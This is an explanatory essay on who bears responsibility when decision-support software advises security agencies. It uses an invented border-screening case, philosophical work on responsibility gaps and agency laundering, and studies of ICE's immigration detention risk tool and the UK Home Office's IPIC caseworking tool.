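# Algorithmic Recommendations in Security Decisions and the Chain of Responsibility

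## Who does what when software advises a security agency

Security agencies use software to help decide which traveller to question, which detainee to release, whose face matches a camera image, and which building to strike. The software usually produces a recommendation, which is a proposed action, ranking or classification, and an official accepts or rejects it. Software that works this way is called a decision-support system. The official whose sign-off turns the recommendation into action is the approver, who formally makes the decision. But several other people shape the decision before the approver sees the recommendation, and any account of who is responsible for a bad outcome has to include them.

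US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs a large system of this kind, which DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) calls a "decision support tool". It compares travellers and cargo with watchlists and with rules that the agency wrote from officers' experience, past cases, trend analysis and raw intelligence. Officers review the matches on travellers. In the version DHS described, the system scored cargo but not travellers, and in some places it automatically held shipments that scored above a threshold.

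### A referral at the border

In an invented case, a border agency buys a system that gives every arriving traveller a score from 0 to 100 and refers anyone above 70 for questioning. One morning Marta Klein, a nurse on her way home from a family visit, scores 74, and officers at the airport hold her for three hours. She has done nothing wrong. Nine years earlier police opened a smuggling inquiry, put her name in the file because a suspect had once used her address, and later cleared her. The agency's copy of the file still shows the inquiry as open.

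The chain of responsibility starts with a senior official who authorises the purchase but has no contact with travellers. Before signing, this official can insist on test results from the agency's own data, a right to inspect the model, or a screen that shows reasons along with the score, but loses most of this leverage afterwards. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes procurement as the moment when a government hands public authority over to the design of a system. He argues that human reviewers come in at the end, when others have already fixed the objectives and weights.

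The vendor, which supplies the software, knows what data it trained the model on and how often the model made mistakes in testing, and it can rebuild the model. It knows little about the state of the agency's files and may never learn that Klein exists.

The next role is the configurer, who sets the weights, thresholds, permitted outputs and defaults. This could be a vendor's engineer, but here it is an analyst in the agency's targeting unit. She gave heavy weight to open inquiries, kept the vendor's default threshold of 70 and made "refer" the preselected button. She can work out how many people a threshold will flag, but not which ones.

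As the data owner, the police records office is responsible for keeping the file correct and current. In this example, only its staff know that the inquiry ended. They can correct the original, but the border system works from a copy, and each copy needs someone to update it. DHS describes the same arrangement for its targeting system, which holds the official record for some kinds of data, copies key elements of many other databases, and queries others without copying them.

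The approver is an officer with a queue in front of him. He sees "74", a one-line reason and Klein's passport. He can override the recommendation and ask her questions, but he can't see how much the old inquiry added to her score or that the file is out of date. He is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that separates two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, people follow a machine's bad advice, as the officer does if he holds Klein. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, as he would if he let through a smuggler who scored 40.

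The last role is the supervisor, the manager who monitors how officers use the system and can change or stop it. This manager can learn almost nothing from a single referral but could learn a great deal from five thousand, provided that someone recorded how each one ended.

### Who chose 70?

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through in a month, 100 of them are smuggling, and the analyst has test results for two thresholds.

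| | Threshold 70 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers flagged, of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Innocent travellers flagged, of 99,900 | 4,995 (5%) | 999 (1%) |
| All travellers flagged | 5,075 | 1,049 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 98.4% | 95.2% |

Neither column contains a technical error. Threshold 70 catches 30 more smugglers than threshold 90 and sends 3,996 more innocent people to an interview room, or about 133 for each additional smuggler. Whether that is justified depends on what the smugglers carry and what happens in the interview room, and testing can't settle the question. At fifteen minutes an interview, threshold 70 takes about 1,270 officer-hours a month and threshold 90 about 260, so an agency could easily end up with the threshold that fits its staffing.

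Klein, at 74, is one of the 3,996. Nobody at the agency decided that people like her should be stopped. The analyst kept the default setting, the supervisor didn't ask about it, and the official who signed the contract didn't know there was a number to choose.

Real screening can produce far more hits than confirmed matches. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* reports official Austrian figures on PNR, the booking records that airlines pass to the authorities. Between February and mid-May 2019, the Austrian unit received 7,633,867 records and got about 490 hits a day that needed further checking. It confirmed 51 matches, and airport staff intervened in 30 cases. At that daily rate, the unit would have had about a thousand hits to check for every confirmed match.

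### Cause, blame, liability and the duty to explain

Whether the officer is responsible for what happened to Klein depends on the kind of responsibility meant. *The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) distinguishes several kinds using a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain is causally responsible because any explanation of the wreck has to mention the drinking. Moral responsibility also requires that the captain had a role that carried a duty to prevent such things, and the capacity to meet that duty, which includes access to the relevant facts. Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns, and it may fall on someone else as well. In Hart's story, the captain is guilty of criminal negligence and the employer has to pay for the losses.

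Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Rubel and colleagues make a version of it part of moral responsibility because, in their view, a responsible person is someone from whom others may properly demand reasons. Inside an agency, however, the person who must explain a decision can be different from the person responsible for it. A minister may have to explain Klein's detention to parliament without being to blame for it, while the analyst who kept the default does not have to explain her choice to anyone.

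Nearly everyone in the chain meets the causal test. Klein would have caught her connecting flight if the officer, the analyst or whoever failed to update the copied file had acted differently. Under the moral test, the officer has the clearest duty but the worst access to the facts.

### Many hands

Political theorists were discussing this problem long before machine learning. Thompson (1980) argued that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for what a state does because many officials contribute to it in many ways, which he called the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, and defended personal responsibility.

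*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying these tests mostly means rejecting bad excuses. The officer might say that any colleague on shift would have referred Klein too, but Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. If the head of targeting says she knew nothing about the file, her ignorance excuses her only if it was not negligent. It was negligent if she should have known that copied files go out of date, even if she did not foresee Klein's case.

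Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to identify anyone responsible for "the harm from the oil spill", but two or three people may be responsible for "the failure to take the usual precautions when drilling the well". Similarly, redescribing "Klein's detention" as "nobody arranged for closed inquiries to drop out of the copy" gives an investigator something to trace.

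Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of the shares. He proposes appointing named people to monitor the organisation's structure and fix its defects, so that if those defects cause harm again, someone has plainly failed to fix them. These people must be both independent and knowledgeable, which is hard to combine because knowledge of an agency comes mostly from insiders. His security example is the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which openly declined to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson understands the political reasoning but thinks the decision harmed the country, because a report that leaves out individual failures is a poor guide for the next official.

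### When nobody could have known

Thompson's difficulty is that too many people contribute to a decision, whereas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), worried that no one might be responsible. He writes that the operator is normally responsible for what a machine does if it works to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is defective. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold, because neither party can predict its behavior any longer. If responsibility requires control, there will be a responsibility gap, meaning that no one can fairly be held responsible for some harms.

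Matthias himself notes that people can inspect and correct a system built from explicit rules, so the kind of rules that DHS describes would not produce his gap at a border agency. A model trained once and then frozen is an intermediate case. There may be no one who can say why it weighs things as it does, but the agency can test it before use and it will not change on its own. Matthias's example of a program that detects lung cancer looks weaker beside the threshold table. Its makers accepted many false alarms in order to miss very few tumours, and he thinks it unjust to blame the programmer for the false alarms. Perhaps it is, but somebody chose that balance of errors, and one can ask that person for reasons. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the later debate into fatalists, who think the gap can't be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb it.

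### Nobody or too many, stated exactly

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, formally distinguish a responsibility gap from diffusion of responsibility. They begin with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formula that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. They interpret this strictly to mean that the person had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. If harm occurs and no one had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. If harm occurs and two or more people had one, there is diffusion of responsibility, and each of them can blame another.

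Now let the analyst configure and the officer approve, in that order, under two different rules.

| Rule | What happens | Who alone could have prevented it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning requires a flag and an approval | Analyst sets 70, officer approves | Analyst, by setting 90; officer, by overriding | Diffusion |
| Release requires a "clear" button and an officer who presses it | Analyst provides the button, officer refers Klein anyway | Officer | One person responsible |
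| Release requires a "clear" button and an officer who presses it | Analyst leaves the button out | Nobody | Gap |

The last row is counterintuitive because neither the officer nor the analyst is responsible under the strict definition. The officer had no button to press, and even if the analyst had provided one, he might not have pressed it. Jiang and Naumov give a similar example, in which a prisoner is spared only if a clemency board and a governor both agree. The board refuses, and neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's life. They also describe another sense of responsibility, "seeing to it", in which whoever makes an outcome certain is responsible for it. In that sense, the analyst is responsible for Klein's detention, so a gap under the strict definition doesn't mean that nobody did anything wrong.

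Responsibility in the first row also depends on knowledge. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, argue that to be responsible, a person must also know which action would have prevented the outcome. They discuss a man who draws the wrong straw. He could have picked the other one, but he couldn't tell them apart, so it seems absurd to blame him. The officer knows he could protect every innocent traveller by clearing everybody, but then he would clear every smuggler too. If his task is to avoid both kinds of mistake, and all he has is "74" and a stale file, he is in much the same position as the man with the straws.

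An agency can't simply eliminate overlapping responsibility. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved that when two people act in turn, each knowing what the other has done, the only way to rule out diffusion is to let one of them decide alone. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) treat overlap as a safeguard and look for procedures that make at least a chosen number of agents responsible for every harmful outcome, so that one can catch another's error. This approach seems right for a border, as long as the agency records who chose what.

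### Where the blame lands

None of this predicts whom people will blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators shut off emergency pumps that they should have left running. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known about clogged filters and kept the reactor running, yet the headlines read "human error". Elish calls the operators' position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the controls takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system rather than the person.

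*No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for formal responsibility for a system without authority over it. Klein's officer has only nominal responsibility if the agency sends him for retraining and leaves the threshold at 70. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for crisis management, warns that requiring a human reviewer may encourage rubber-stamping and move responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

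Agency laundering describes the conduct of people who escape blame. Rubel and colleagues define it by five conditions: a person is morally responsible for some domain, gives a process or another party a causal part in it, credits that process or party with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, thereby obscures their own causal part, and as a result fails to account properly for what happens. Suppose the security agency's director tells Klein's lawyer that an objective system selected Klein. All five conditions hold, because the agency bought the system, accepted the threshold and could have changed either. If the director had instead said "we chose 70, we knew it would stop about five thousand innocent people a month, and here is why", there would be no laundering, though the policy might still be bad.

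Rubel and colleagues observe that a human in the loop can be used for laundering just as well as a machine can, so the director might say that a trained officer made the final decision. Appealing to a responsibility gap can also be laundering, if a manufacturer claims that its product was too opaque for anyone to foresee the harm.

### The simpler view

To hold the officer responsible for acting on a tool's advice, one has to show that he had the time, the information and the authority to decide otherwise, and that will differ from one agency to the next. Many people would find this overcomplicated. They would say that a tool can't bear responsibility, so the official who acts on its advice always does. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* defends the first half of that argument, holding that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate to machines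 and that the ethical failure lies in letting responsibility slide onto the machine. The second half also has good support. The officer accepted a post that includes the power to refuse, Klein is owed an answer from a person, and an approver who expects to answer for every referral has a reason to look twice. Thompson's treatment of excuses supports this view more than the opposing one. But the argument establishes only that some human is responsible. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* sets out the same premise and points out that it leaves open which humans are responsible and whether they had enough control.

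## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

Officials at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that detains and deports people, repeatedly changed the settings of a system called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) until it could no longer recommend releasing anyone. In Marta Klein's case, by contrast, the score depended on a default that an analyst never changed.

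The RCA began as a reform. In 2009 Dora Schriro, who had run Arizona's prisons, reviewed immigration detention for DHS. ICE was holding about 32,100 people a day, up from 20,000 in 2001, and had no protocol for measuring whether they were dangerous or likely to abscond. Schriro recommended a risk tool so that ICE could detain high-risk people and release the rest. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) traces the RCA to her report. ICE piloted the RCA in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. According to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), it then guided between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year.

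Congress requires ICE to detain some people whatever their risk, including many recent border crossers, people with certain convictions and most people with final removal orders. For others, ICE may detain them while their deportation cases go on, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions. The regulations require ICE to decide case by case, based on danger and flight risk. The RCA mattered most for this second group.

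### From database to custody decision

An ICE officer first linked the arrested person to any existing records, updated their entry in the FBI's criminal history database and entered the grounds for deportation. The software used these records to fill in much of the assessment. The officer then asked about vulnerabilities such as serious illness, pregnancy, past torture or sole care of a child. The software checked whether detention was mandatory, then calculated two scores.

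The danger score came mainly from criminal records, including charges that prosecutors had dropped. In the first version, the offence behind the arrest added between 2 and 7 points depending on its severity, and older convictions generally counted for less. Drink-driving and domestic violence scored 7, the same as homicide, even though ICE's own severity scale ranked both as low. A total of 4 or less meant low danger, and 12 or more meant high. The flight score came mostly from an interview. Family ties, a stable address or a lawyer lowered it, and earlier deportations raised it. Low flight risk required a score of −5 or less, so a person needed many ties to qualify.

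The software used the two levels to make one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain with bond (and a suggested amount), leave the decision to a supervisor, or release. The officer agreed or gave reasons for disagreeing, and then an ICE supervisor made the final decision. In the terms used for the border case, the supervisor was the approver and officials at headquarters were the configurers. Those officials also monitored how the field offices used the tool.

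An immigration judge could reconsider the decision, but the detainee had to request a hearing, which could take weeks to arrange. Evans and Koulish cite figures showing that judges had denied bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001. They also found that ICE kept the RCA's output from judges, detainees and their lawyers, so nobody at the hearing could challenge a wrong entry or a strange scoring weight.

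### Nineteen versions

Evans and Koulish spent years obtaining the scoring rules through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. DHS first replied that it had no records describing how the tool calculated risk. The documents it eventually released cover 19 versions, with major changes in January 2014 and February 2015. The table, drawn from Koulish and Evans, gives the recommendation for each pair of risk levels. It leaves out people subject to mandatory detention, whom the tool generally recommended detaining without bond regardless of their scores.

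| Danger | Flight risk | First version | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain with bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
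| Medium | High | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Low | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Medium | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

The table understates the change, because ICE also altered what counted as low, medium and high. For example, suppose a man's only conviction was for drug possession two years ago, and his family ties made him a low flight risk. Under the first version, the conviction scored 2, which meant low danger, and the tool recommended release. In January 2014, ICE moved drug possession up to moderate severity, worth 4 points, and cut the maximum for low danger from 4 to 3. The same record now made him a medium danger, and the tool left his case to a supervisor. If his flight risk had been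 medium instead, the tool's output would have changed from "supervisor decides" to "detain without bond" in February 2015.

ICE told its field offices in a memo that the January 2014 changes were meant to fit the scores to its priorities and the decisions its staff were already making. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". One would normally judge a risk tool by whether the people it recommends releasing come to court and whether they commit crimes. Koulish and Evans found that ICE never tested the danger score against reoffending and never had outsiders validate the flight score. ICE used the override rate as a core measure of how well the tool worked.

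An override rate is worth monitoring, but a high one can mean either that the tool is wrong or that the officials are. ICE treated its high rate as a fault in the tool. An agency that repeatedly changes its software in response to overrides will end up with software that reproduces its staff's habits, and their agreement with it will not be evidence that either is right.

The 2014 changes hurt people with criminal records but helped some people without them. Two rows of the table became more lenient, ICE classified burglary and petty larceny as less severe, and a low flight score became easier to get.

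The February 2015 version followed new enforcement priorities from the Obama administration, which had promised to pursue "felons, not families" and also made recent arrivals a priority. ICE now added 14 points to the flight score for entering the country without authorisation after January 2014, and high flight risk began at 9. Community ties could still lower the score by one point each for living with close family, six months at the same address, military service, a citizen spouse or child, and property. A recent arrival with all five would still score 9 and be rated high risk. The score no longer counted having a lawyer or having broken the terms of an earlier bond.

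Deciding whom to arrest first is different from predicting who will flee. An asylum seeker who arrived in 2015 and had a lawyer and an American husband would have good reasons to appear in court, but an official reading her file would have seen "high flight risk" and might have taken it as an assessment of her individually. The same version also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Nationwide, ICE detained 73% of the people in Koulish and Evans's data without bond under the first version, 78% under the second and 92% under the third. Those figures include mandatory detention and reflect changes in whom ICE arrested, so the software can't account for all of the increase.

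### Officers changed before the software did

In early 2017, President Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their cases are pending. The RCA recommended release for the last time on 5 June 2017. In a statement quoted by the ABA Journal, DHS later said it had removed the release option "to better align" ICE's processes with the order.

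By then, officials in New York had already begun to reject the tool's release recommendations. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) studied records of 33,413 cases that ICE's New York field office handled between 2013 and 2019, which the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. They grouped the cases by risk level, date and software version and compared the tool's recommendations with final decisions, focusing on people whom ICE was free to release. Among people with low danger scores, ICE supervisors overrode the tool in about 15% of cases in February 2017 and in almost 40% by May. The rate fell quickly in June, when the new version came in.

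Koulish and Evans conclude that the officers trained the algorithm. The timing is consistent with this, as is *The Human Factor*, a separate study by Koulish and Calvo (2021) that describes how officers' dissent fed into harsher scoring rules. For 2014, the memo is direct evidence because ICE wrote that it wanted fewer overrides. The evidence for 2017 is weaker because the officers and the people who maintained the software were both responding to the same president, and DHS's explanation refers to his order and does not mention overrides. Overrides also fell in June partly because the tool had stopped recommending release, which left officers no release recommendations to override.

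The study is also limited to one field office. Its tables have different totals, and one counts 38,324 detentions, more than the number of cases in the study, so the direction of the trends is more reliable than the exact percentages. "Low risk" means only that the tool gave a low score under rules that kept changing, and is not an independent measure of danger.

A second analysis of New York records supports the main finding. David Hausman, a political scientist who was a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019, analysed 20,433 decisions on behalf of the people who sued ICE. The table uses counts from *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) for people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk.

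| Year | Low-risk cases | Tool recommended release | ICE released or offered bond | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 85 | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 36 | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 158 (97%) |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 3 | 67 (96%) |

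In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 of these people, all before the June change. ICE released or offered bond to only 36 low-risk people in the whole year, so its officials must have rejected at least 112 of the 148 recommendations.

In 2018, the RCA recommended detention for 19 of 163 low-risk people and left the other 144 to an ICE supervisor, which complicates the usual description of it as a tool that could only recommend detention. ICE released five people in total, so supervisors detained at least 139 of the 144 without any recommendation to do so. Automation bias can't explain those decisions, though the supervisors may have been following orders or their managers' example.

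### Did the missing option matter?

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) tests whether removing the release recommendation changed decisions, since it might have had no effect if officials were already detaining nearly everyone. The paper compares decisions just before and just after the change on 5 June 2017. The share of people whom ICE released, either outright or on bond, fell by about half, from around 10% to around 5%. The new software probably caused this sudden drop, because the political climate and the mix of people under arrest were shifting throughout the year, and there is no obvious reason why either would have changed sharply on that day.

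The same update made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often and recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. If officers had been using the recommendation as one piece of evidence among several, they should have noticed that it had become much less selective and relied on it less. But they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the tool's advice.

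Before the change, officials overrode release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges defer so completely to a tool's detention recommendations, and he suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. Unlike ICE officers, judges don't report to the people who configure the software. An ICE officer who wanted to release someone in the summer of 2017 had to send a supervisor a written reason for disagreeing with the tool, and could expect to be overruled.

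Hausman can't separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of changes to the flight scores in the same update, and his data don't include race or nationality. But his estimate is the best evidence that the people who configured the tool caused detentions that would not otherwise have happened. Officers and supervisors kept the legal power to release people, unlike the officer in the border example, whose screen had no "clear" button. Responsibility is therefore shared between ICE's headquarters, which made release less likely, and the approvers in the field, who could still have ordered it.

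### A policy that ICE said did not exist

Outsiders learned about the change a year later, when Reuters reported it in June 2018. ICE's spokesman responded that agency personnel could still override the tool, according to Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool to Make Sure It Can Always Keep Immigrants Locked Up* (2018). ICE also said the RCA could still make recommendations on bond. In the New York data, it made none in the 11,185 cases after 13 February 2015.

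On 28 February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*, on behalf of people held without bond by ICE's New York office. Their complaint alleged a "No-Release Policy" and stated that ICE had released 47% of low-risk people between 2013 and June 2017, but 3% from then until September 2019.

The 47% and 3% figures don't measure the same thing. Hausman's declaration shows that the 47% includes both people ICE released outright (40%) and people it offered bond (7%), while the 3% counts only outright releases. Including bond offers raises the second figure to about 4%, or 12 of 322 people, so the gap is nearly as large. The records don't show who managed to pay bond, so the figures that include bond offers may overstate how many people were released.

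The choice of starting date matters more, because the 47% is an average over more than four years and obscures a sharp change in early 2015. Among everyone in the New York data, ICE detained 60% without bond in 2014, 92% in 2015 and 94% in 2016. In 2015 it also removed the bond recommendation and rewrote the flight score. New York's biggest shift towards detention came under Obama, before the Trump administration removed the last route to a release recommendation.

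According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE's main argument in court was that the no-release policy did not exist and officers were using their discretion in each case. Its defence depended on this, because ICE conceded that such a policy would conflict with the immigration statute and its own regulations, at least without a formal rule-making process.

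Judge Alvin Hellerstein did not believe it. On 31 March 2020 he ordered the New York office to stop applying release standards any stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. In his written opinion in May he found it likely that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed, pointing to a "substantial increase in detention rates" from 2017. He took that phrase from Hausman's declaration, which gives these rates for all cases in the New York office:

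| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 16% (2,227 of 13,532) | Under 2% (109 of 6,788) |
| Offered bond | 13% (1,719 of 13,532) | Under 0.1% (4 of 6,901) |

Officials had written a policy into the RCA. DHS had already said publicly that it removed the release option to carry out a presidential order. The falling release rate does not by itself prove that a policy existed, and a preliminary injunction is not a final verdict. ICE might have been arresting more dangerous people, but that would not explain why it also stopped releasing people whom its own tool rated as low risk. After the change, each detainee's file still looked like an individual assessment, because it contained two scores, a recommendation, an officer's response and a supervisor's decision. Telling the court that officers had used their discretion comes close to agency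 laundering, since it attributes to them a result that headquarters had made much more likely.

Part of what ICE did is defensible. Elected governments are entitled to change detention policy, and an agency that adopts a new policy has to update its forms and software. If ICE had left the release option in place, its officers would have kept receiving advice that contradicted their instructions. The objection is that ICE made the change without publishing a rule, which opponents could have commented on and challenged from the first day. Hausman suggests that agencies should make policy changes like this as openly as any others.

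The injunction was hard to enforce. In May 2020 the judge refused ICE's request to modify it and gave the agency until 5 June to reconsider the custody of everyone the injunction covered. In December the plaintiffs asked him to enforce it. They settled with ICE in 2022, and the court later issued a further order to comply. The injunction's standard was also weak, because it was based on the period before June 2017. By June 2017 the tool had not recommended bond for more than two years, and New York officials had spent that spring overriding its release recommendations.

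### Detention decisions in 2026

It is unclear whether ICE officers still complete the RCA in 2026. Risk algorithms remain an issue for immigration lawyers, and *Detained by Design* (Khanal, 2026) criticises their growing use in humanitarian cases. ICE also supervises people outside its detention centres through its Alternatives to Detention programme. About 180,700 people were enrolled in spring 2026, according to RAICES (2026), a legal aid organisation in Texas.

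A risk score may no longer matter for many detainees, because ICE has adopted a reading of the law under which danger and flight risk are irrelevant. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* describes the guidance, issued on 8 July 2025. It requires ICE to detain anyone who entered the country between official crossing points, however long ago, and to hold them without a bond hearing until their case ends. More than 300 judges had rejected the policy by February 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026).

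The memo went further than the 2017 software change, but it was much easier to challenge. It came from a named official, Acting Director Todd Lyons, and set out a legal claim that a judge could read and reject. To challenge the software change, the plaintiffs in New York first had to analyse 20,433 custody decisions to convince a judge that a policy existed.

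## The UK Home Office's tool for choosing immigration enforcement cases

The UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration and policing, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which migrant's case an official should take up next and what to do about it. As with ICE's tool, an official accepts or rejects each recommendation and has to explain a rejection. But ICE's tool assessed people whom officers had already arrested, while IPIC is used earlier, to help determine whose file an official opens.

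Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from a dispute over a freedom-of-information request. In October 2023 someone asked the Home Office for the tool's latest impact assessment, its training materials and the information caseworkers see on screen. The Home Office withheld most of this, and the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the Home Office's description of the tool at length.

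### How a case reaches the caseworker

IPIC applies what the Home Office calls business rules to the widest possible pool of records. Each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions, then proposes "what the next immigration action to be considered could be". Managers narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software returns a ranked list. A member of staff then works through the list, accepting each recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejecting it if not.

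The Home Office keeps the rules secret, but an invented one shows how they might work. It selects people whose permission to stay has expired, leaves out anyone with a pending appeal, and recommends that a caseworker consider returning the rest to their home countries. Daniel Mensah's visa ran out two years ago, so the rule selects him. A manager narrows the list to one city, which puts Mensah fourth out of thirty. If he lodged an appeal last week and nobody has recorded it yet, he is on the list by mistake, and the caseworker may be the only person who could notice.

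The campaign group Privacy International learned more about the tool from redacted guides and documents that lawyers had obtained. According to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the tool can draw on a person's name, gender, nationality, date of birth and detention history, and potentially on health records and criminal convictions. Users can filter cases by ten criteria, including location. The tool also uses "associations data", which links people to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system; Marta Klein was stopped at the airport because of a link of this kind.

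The Home Office built IPIC itself and told the ICO that the tool "is not trained", which suggests that people wrote its rules and that it did not learn them from past cases. On that description, it is closer to an elaborate database search than to AI, as critics often call it. Matthias's responsibility gap therefore doesn't arise, as with the DHS targeting rules. There is also no outside vendor to blame, because the same department writes the rules and employs both the managers who narrow the lists and the caseworkers who approve the results. When a recommendation is wrong, outsiders can easily tell which ministry is responsible, but not which office inside it made the mistake.

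### What a priority order decides

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should work on, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on bail. The department also said it does not use the tool for decisions on visas, permission to stay, removal directions, bail or bail conditions.

Privacy International understood the training materials differently. Its October 2024 analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, reported that the materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit can apply to stay. The requester made a similar argument to the ICO, which was not persuaded.

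Both accounts could be literally true. The tool can recommend reviewing someone's bail conditions this week without recommending what those conditions should be. But the order of the list can matter as much as the decision in each case. An enforcement team can't pursue everyone who is liable to removal, so a person near the bottom may hear nothing for years.

When the Home Office argued for keeping the criteria secret, it warned that people who knew them could make their cases "extremely low priority, thereby effectively evading lawful enforcement action". If a low place on the list can amount to escaping enforcement, the people who set the order help decide who faces it before any caseworker opens a file. Even if caseworkers judged every case correctly, the department could still end up removing mostly people from one city or one country because a manager had set a filter.

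Privacy International says that IPIC can filter by nationality and argues that this may be direct discrimination. A manager could have a practical reason to use such a filter, such as a government's recent agreement to take its citizens back. But in 2020, under threat of a lawsuit, the Home Office withdrew another algorithm, which sorted visa applications and treated some nationalities differently from others.

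### Accepting is easier to justify than rejecting

According to internal documents that Privacy International obtained, an official who rejects a recommendation has to give an explanation, while one who accepts it does not. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Privacy International infers that officials with a backlog will approve recommendations without much thought. In a hypothetical case, a caseworker has 40 recommendations to review, and needs eight minutes to read each file properly and another four to write up a rejection. If ten of the recommendations are wrong, doing the job well takes six hours. She could accept all 40 in a few minutes without reading any files. She couldn't reject all 40 that quickly, partly because of the time needed to write the explanations, but mainly because it is hard to explain what is wrong with a recommendation without having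 read the file.

The time limits could have a similar effect when she reconsiders a decision. If she starts to doubt Monday's decisions on Friday, she may still be able to change a rejection to an acceptance but be too late to change an acceptance to a rejection.

Both features could have innocent explanations. When officials explain why they rejected a recommendation, they can help the people who maintain the rules see where a rule is going wrong, whereas most officials who accept one would have little to add beyond their agreement. And once an official has acted on an acceptance in another system, changing it in IPIC could leave the two systems with conflicting records.

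Privacy International's argument also omits a step. The Home Office told the ICO that accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action by itself, because staff still have to enter the action in the main caseworking systems. A caseworker who has to enter the action and then carry it out might clear her queue faster by rejecting recommendations. If a different team does the follow-up work, accepting them is faster. The pressure on her depends partly on how her office divides the work.

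The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. That is better than ICE's practice of treating a high override rate as a fault in its tool. But the lack of targets doesn't show how often officials accept recommendations, and the Home Office gave the ICO no acceptance rates. Even a very high rate could mean that the rules are good rather than that caseworkers aren't checking properly. To find out, someone would have to record how long caseworkers spend on each case and have a second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first official decided, examine a sample of the accepted recommendations.

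The department's own checks seem to be narrower than that. The requester asked how the department makes sure that IPIC doesn't recommend the wrong people for enforcement. The department replied that it checks all data and business rules once a year using a random sample, and that "the final decision always rests with the caseworker".

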